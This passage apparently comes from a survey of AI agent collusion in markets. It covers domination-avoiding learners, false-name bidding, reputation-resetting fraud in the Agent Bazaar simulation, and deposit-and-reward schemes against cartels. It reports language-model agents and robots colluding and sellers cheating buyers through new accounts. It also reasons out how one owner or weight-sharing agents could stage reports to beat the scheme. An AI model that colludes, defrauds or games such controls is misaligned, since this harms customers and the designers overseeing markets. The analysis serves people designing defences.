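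The contrast with the GPT-4 experiment shows how much depends on the market. A small price cut wins every customer who can see it when products are identical, but only some of them when products differ. Karten's team reduced bankruptcies in many settings by telling some firms to keep prices above cost and never follow competitors down. This remedy can conflict with preventing collusion, because a cartel would give its members much the same instruction.

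### Learners that cannot collude

Some learning methods rule out tacit collusion in this kind of market. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, define them by a simple test. Write rˢ(a) for what action a earned, or would have earned, in round s. Action a is δ-dominated by another action a′ up to round t if

(number of rounds s ≤ t in which rˢ(a) ≥ rˢ(a′)) ≤ δt.

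With δ = 0.01, for example, a′ must have beaten a in at least 99% of rounds. A learner is domination-avoiding if, for any ε > 0, there is some δ > 0 for which it plays δ-dominated actions in at most a fraction ε of rounds in the long run. Such a learner learns to avoid actions that some single alternative would almost always have beaten.

When two such learners set prices, they first stop using the highest price, because some lower price earns more whatever the rival charges. Once both have almost stopped using it, some lower price also earns more than the next-highest one, so they drop that too, and so on. They drop prices that are too low in a similar way. Nisan and Zerah prove that in a market with two equal firms and the kind of demand that Calvano's team used, this process eventually leaves only prices within two grid steps of the competitive price. On Calvano's grid, that means within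 about 0.08 of the competitive price of 1.47.

Domination-avoiding learners include standard methods such as multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions that would have earned more, and follow the perturbed leader, which adds random noise to past results and picks the action that did best. In simulations with 15 prices and a million rounds, both settled at the competitive price, while Q-learning did not. A domination-avoiding learner remains in the class when given a finite memory of past prices.

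The ordinary no-regret property, which Kolumbus and colleagues assumed for their bidders, does not guarantee competition. Nisan and Zerah show this with a market where customers always buy from one of two firms, production is free and the competitive price is 2. To illustrate their construction, suppose both firms charge 10 in about 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, always switching together. Each earns 9.90 a round on average. The best fixed price, about 993, would have earned 9.82, so neither firm regrets its behaviour. Yet in every round when both charged 10, a price of 8 would have earned more, which is the kind of evidence that makes a domination-avoiding learner give up a price.

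The theorem's main gap is that it leaves out learners with foresight. A domination-avoiding learner compares actions only by what they earn in the same round, whereas a Q-learner can accept a lower profit now because it has learned that a price cut leads to a price war. Fish's agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, so nothing suggests that the theorem covers them. The theorem also requires every agent in the market to be domination-avoiding, and its result concerns the long run, without establishing how soon prices fall.

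The theorem also does not prevent explicit side payments, because these change what each action earns and therefore which actions the learners give up. Short-sightedness can also leave the agents worse off, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting always earns more in the current round, so domination-avoiding agents will learn to defect even when both would gain from cooperating.

In a payment economy, the incentive to collude depends on the period over which training counts an agent's profit. Chang's team scored each bid only on the profit from its own turn, so training did not reward agents for giving up profit now to gain more later. An economy that copies the agents with the highest lifetime wealth does reward this. An agent that bids low to keep its rivals bidding low could then have more descendants than one that takes every immediate gain. This prediction is an inference from the selection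 rule, not an observed result.

### One party with several names

A cartel of separate agents has to stop its members from cheating, which isn't a problem when one party runs them all. A rule is false-name-proof if no party can gain by taking part under several names. This is stronger than truthfulness, which assumes that each party has one identity.

The second-price auction for a single turn meets the requirement for bidders, because an extra account can only raise the price a winning party pays or leave it unchanged. The requirement can fail when an auction sells several goods that are worth more together. In the earlier example of the radio licences, a party that bid for each licence through a separate account could beat a rival that valued the pair more, and pay nothing.

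Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied bidding under false names in a 2004 paper on combinatorial auctions, which let bidders name a price for a group of goods. They proved that no false-name-proof rule for such auctions can always give the goods to those who value them most. They also showed that Vickrey's rule is safe from false names if, roughly, each additional bidder adds less to the total value as the number of bidders grows.

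A designer can avoid the fraud by selling the two goods only as a pair in a second-price auction. The party would then have to outbid its rival for both goods, and extra accounts would not help. But suppose one honest bidder values the pair at 100 and two others each value one good at 60. Splitting the pair between those two would create 120 of value, while the bundled sale gives it to the first bidder and creates only 100, so preventing the fraud loses 20 of value. The "wide market" described earlier would face the same trade-off.

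Bittensor takes a different approach and weights validators by stake, so splitting one holding among several accounts adds no voting power.

### Sellers that discard a bad reputation

False names also help sellers, because a new name has no history. Agent Bazaar includes a used-car market with 12 sellers and 12 buyers, all run by language models. Buyers see a description of the car, its price and the seller's reputation, which is the share of positive votes among the seller's last ten. One dishonest party controls some of the seller accounts and advertises poor cars as better ones, in varied writing styles. When an account's reputation falls below 0.3, the party retires that account and opens a new one, which starts with a reputation of 0.8.

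The researchers built this strategy into the simulation, so the results show how well buyers resist it, not whether sellers would discover it. With three dishonest accounts, all three buyer models kept the fraudulent share of revenue below 5%. With nine, the share rose to between 10% and 17%, still far below the 75% of sellers that were dishonest. It was higher for buyers running on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 than for those on Gemini 3 Flash. But the buyers protected themselves partly by buying less. Bids fell from about ten per round to six, which also takes business from honest sellers.

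Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations, while those of the dishonest accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but ordinary buyers did not use this difference systematically. Karten and colleagues therefore wrote a "Skeptical Guardian" prompt that instructs a buyer to compare the price, description and reputation and to review its past purchases. With six dishonest accounts and Gemini buyers, the prompt cut the fraudulent share of revenue by roughly 30% at a similar volume of trade. Buyers went from large losses to nearly breaking even.

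The team also used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters as a guardian, adding dishonest accounts as the guardian improved. Its detection rate rose from 88% to 92%. This gain is small, since the rate moved between 87% and 95% during training, although the task was also getting harder. The trained guardian bought from honest sellers only 17% to 33% of the time. It also faced a seller with a fixed strategy, and a seller that kept learning could look for descriptions the guardian accepts.

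None of these buyers changes the reward for starting again with a new account. A poor car in the simulation is worth $5,000. In an invented example, an account sells three of them for $30,000 each before its reputation collapses, so the fraud brings in an extra $75,000. To deter this, a deposit forfeited for fraud would have to exceed $75,000, and honest newcomers would have to put down the same deposit. Giving new accounts a low starting reputation would require no deposit, but it would also make it harder for honest newcomers to get their first customers.

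### Making members distrust one another

Another way to attack a coalition is to exploit the conflicts inside it. In 1997, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort analysed contracts for agents who can make secret agreements but don't know one another's private information. Suppose two contractors each have a cost of 10 or 30 and want to overcharge a customer together. To divide the gain, each needs to know the other's cost, but each can get a larger share by overstating its own. The cartel therefore has the same difficulty as the customer in learning its members' true costs. A collusion-proof contract is designed so that no secret agreement the contractors could sustain despite this difficulty would leave them better off.

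Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, offer a more direct incentive to betray the group. Every agent pays a deposit D when it joins. The first member to report a cartel, with evidence and before any damage occurs, receives the deposits of the others. If the cartel has n members, the reward is (n − 1)D. Reporting pays at least as much as colluding when

(n − 1)D ≥ (M/N + S)(r − c) + kc.

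The right-hand side is what a member earns by colluding. M tasks are shared among N agents, so M/N is a fair share, and S is the number of extra tasks the member gets through the cartel. Each task pays r and costs c to do. The last term is the saving from k tasks that the member charges for but doesn't perform.

For example, suppose there are 100 tasks that each pay 100 and cost 60. If a cartel of two takes them all, each member earns 50 × 40 = 2,000, so D must be at least 2,000. If each member also skips ten of its tasks, it saves another 600 and D must be at least 2,600. Liu's team recommend a simpler formula, D ≥ M(r − c)/2, which gives 2,000 in both cases because it leaves out the skipped tasks. A designer who can't rule out skipped work should use the full inequality.

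The team tested the scheme in a simulation with ten agents run by Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek models. With no deposit, every agent colluded. With the models' randomness turned off, a deposit of 1,000 stopped collusion among Gemini agents, and 2,000 stopped it among DeepSeek agents. At the highest randomness setting, a deposit of 3,000 to 4,000 was needed to bring collusion near zero for all three models. The reward for reporters mattered as well as the penalty. Without it, 53% of DeepSeek agents still colluded at a deposit of 4,000.

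Liu and colleagues also observed an unplanned cartel in a small demonstration with real robots. Two arms competed to pick up blocks, and a robot car could move around the table. One arm offered the car a share of its profits to block the other, and the car then invited both arms to bid for its help. Once the deposits and rewards were in place, the agents declined to collude. Liu and colleagues describe these conversations but don't say how many trials they ran.

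A cartel can deter reporting by demanding its own loyalty deposit from each member, which a member forfeits if it reports. The scheme counters this by keeping reports anonymous, using a signature that shows only that some agent in a group signed. Without anonymity, collusion among DeepSeek agents rose from 63% to 85% at a deposit of 1,000. Anonymity offers little protection in a cartel of two, because if only the two members knew of the plan, the one that didn't report knows who did.

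### When the members are one party

Liu's team assume that every agent is an independent party, and the inequality fails without that assumption. Suppose one owner runs five colluding accounts, each with a deposit of 1,000. If one account reports the other four, it gains 4,000 and they lose 4,000. The owner gains nothing overall and gives up the cartel's profits, so no deposit is large enough to make reporting worthwhile.

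The reward is meant to break up coalitions, but it can help such an owner if training selects on individual balances. The owner could stage a cartel and have one account report it, which would move 4,000 into that account without a suspicious payment between accounts. The reporting account would then look like the most successful of the five and be copied more often.

Agents that share weights raise a similar difficulty even if their accounts are separate. If all five follow the same policy and rush to report, each has a one-in-five chance of being first, so its expected gain is 4,000/5 − 4 × 1,000/5 = 0. If all five stay silent, they keep the profits of collusion, so training the shared weights on the group's average income would favour silence. Both this result and the staged report are calculations from the payment rule, and no experiment has tested them.

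Laffont and Martimort's approach also weakens when one owner controls several accounts, because the owner already knows all their costs and doesn't need to bargain with them. A laboratory can treat all copies of a model as one party with one balance because it knows which agents share weights, but an open market has no such record. The identity checks in Liu's scheme can establish who registered an account, but not whose instructions it follows.
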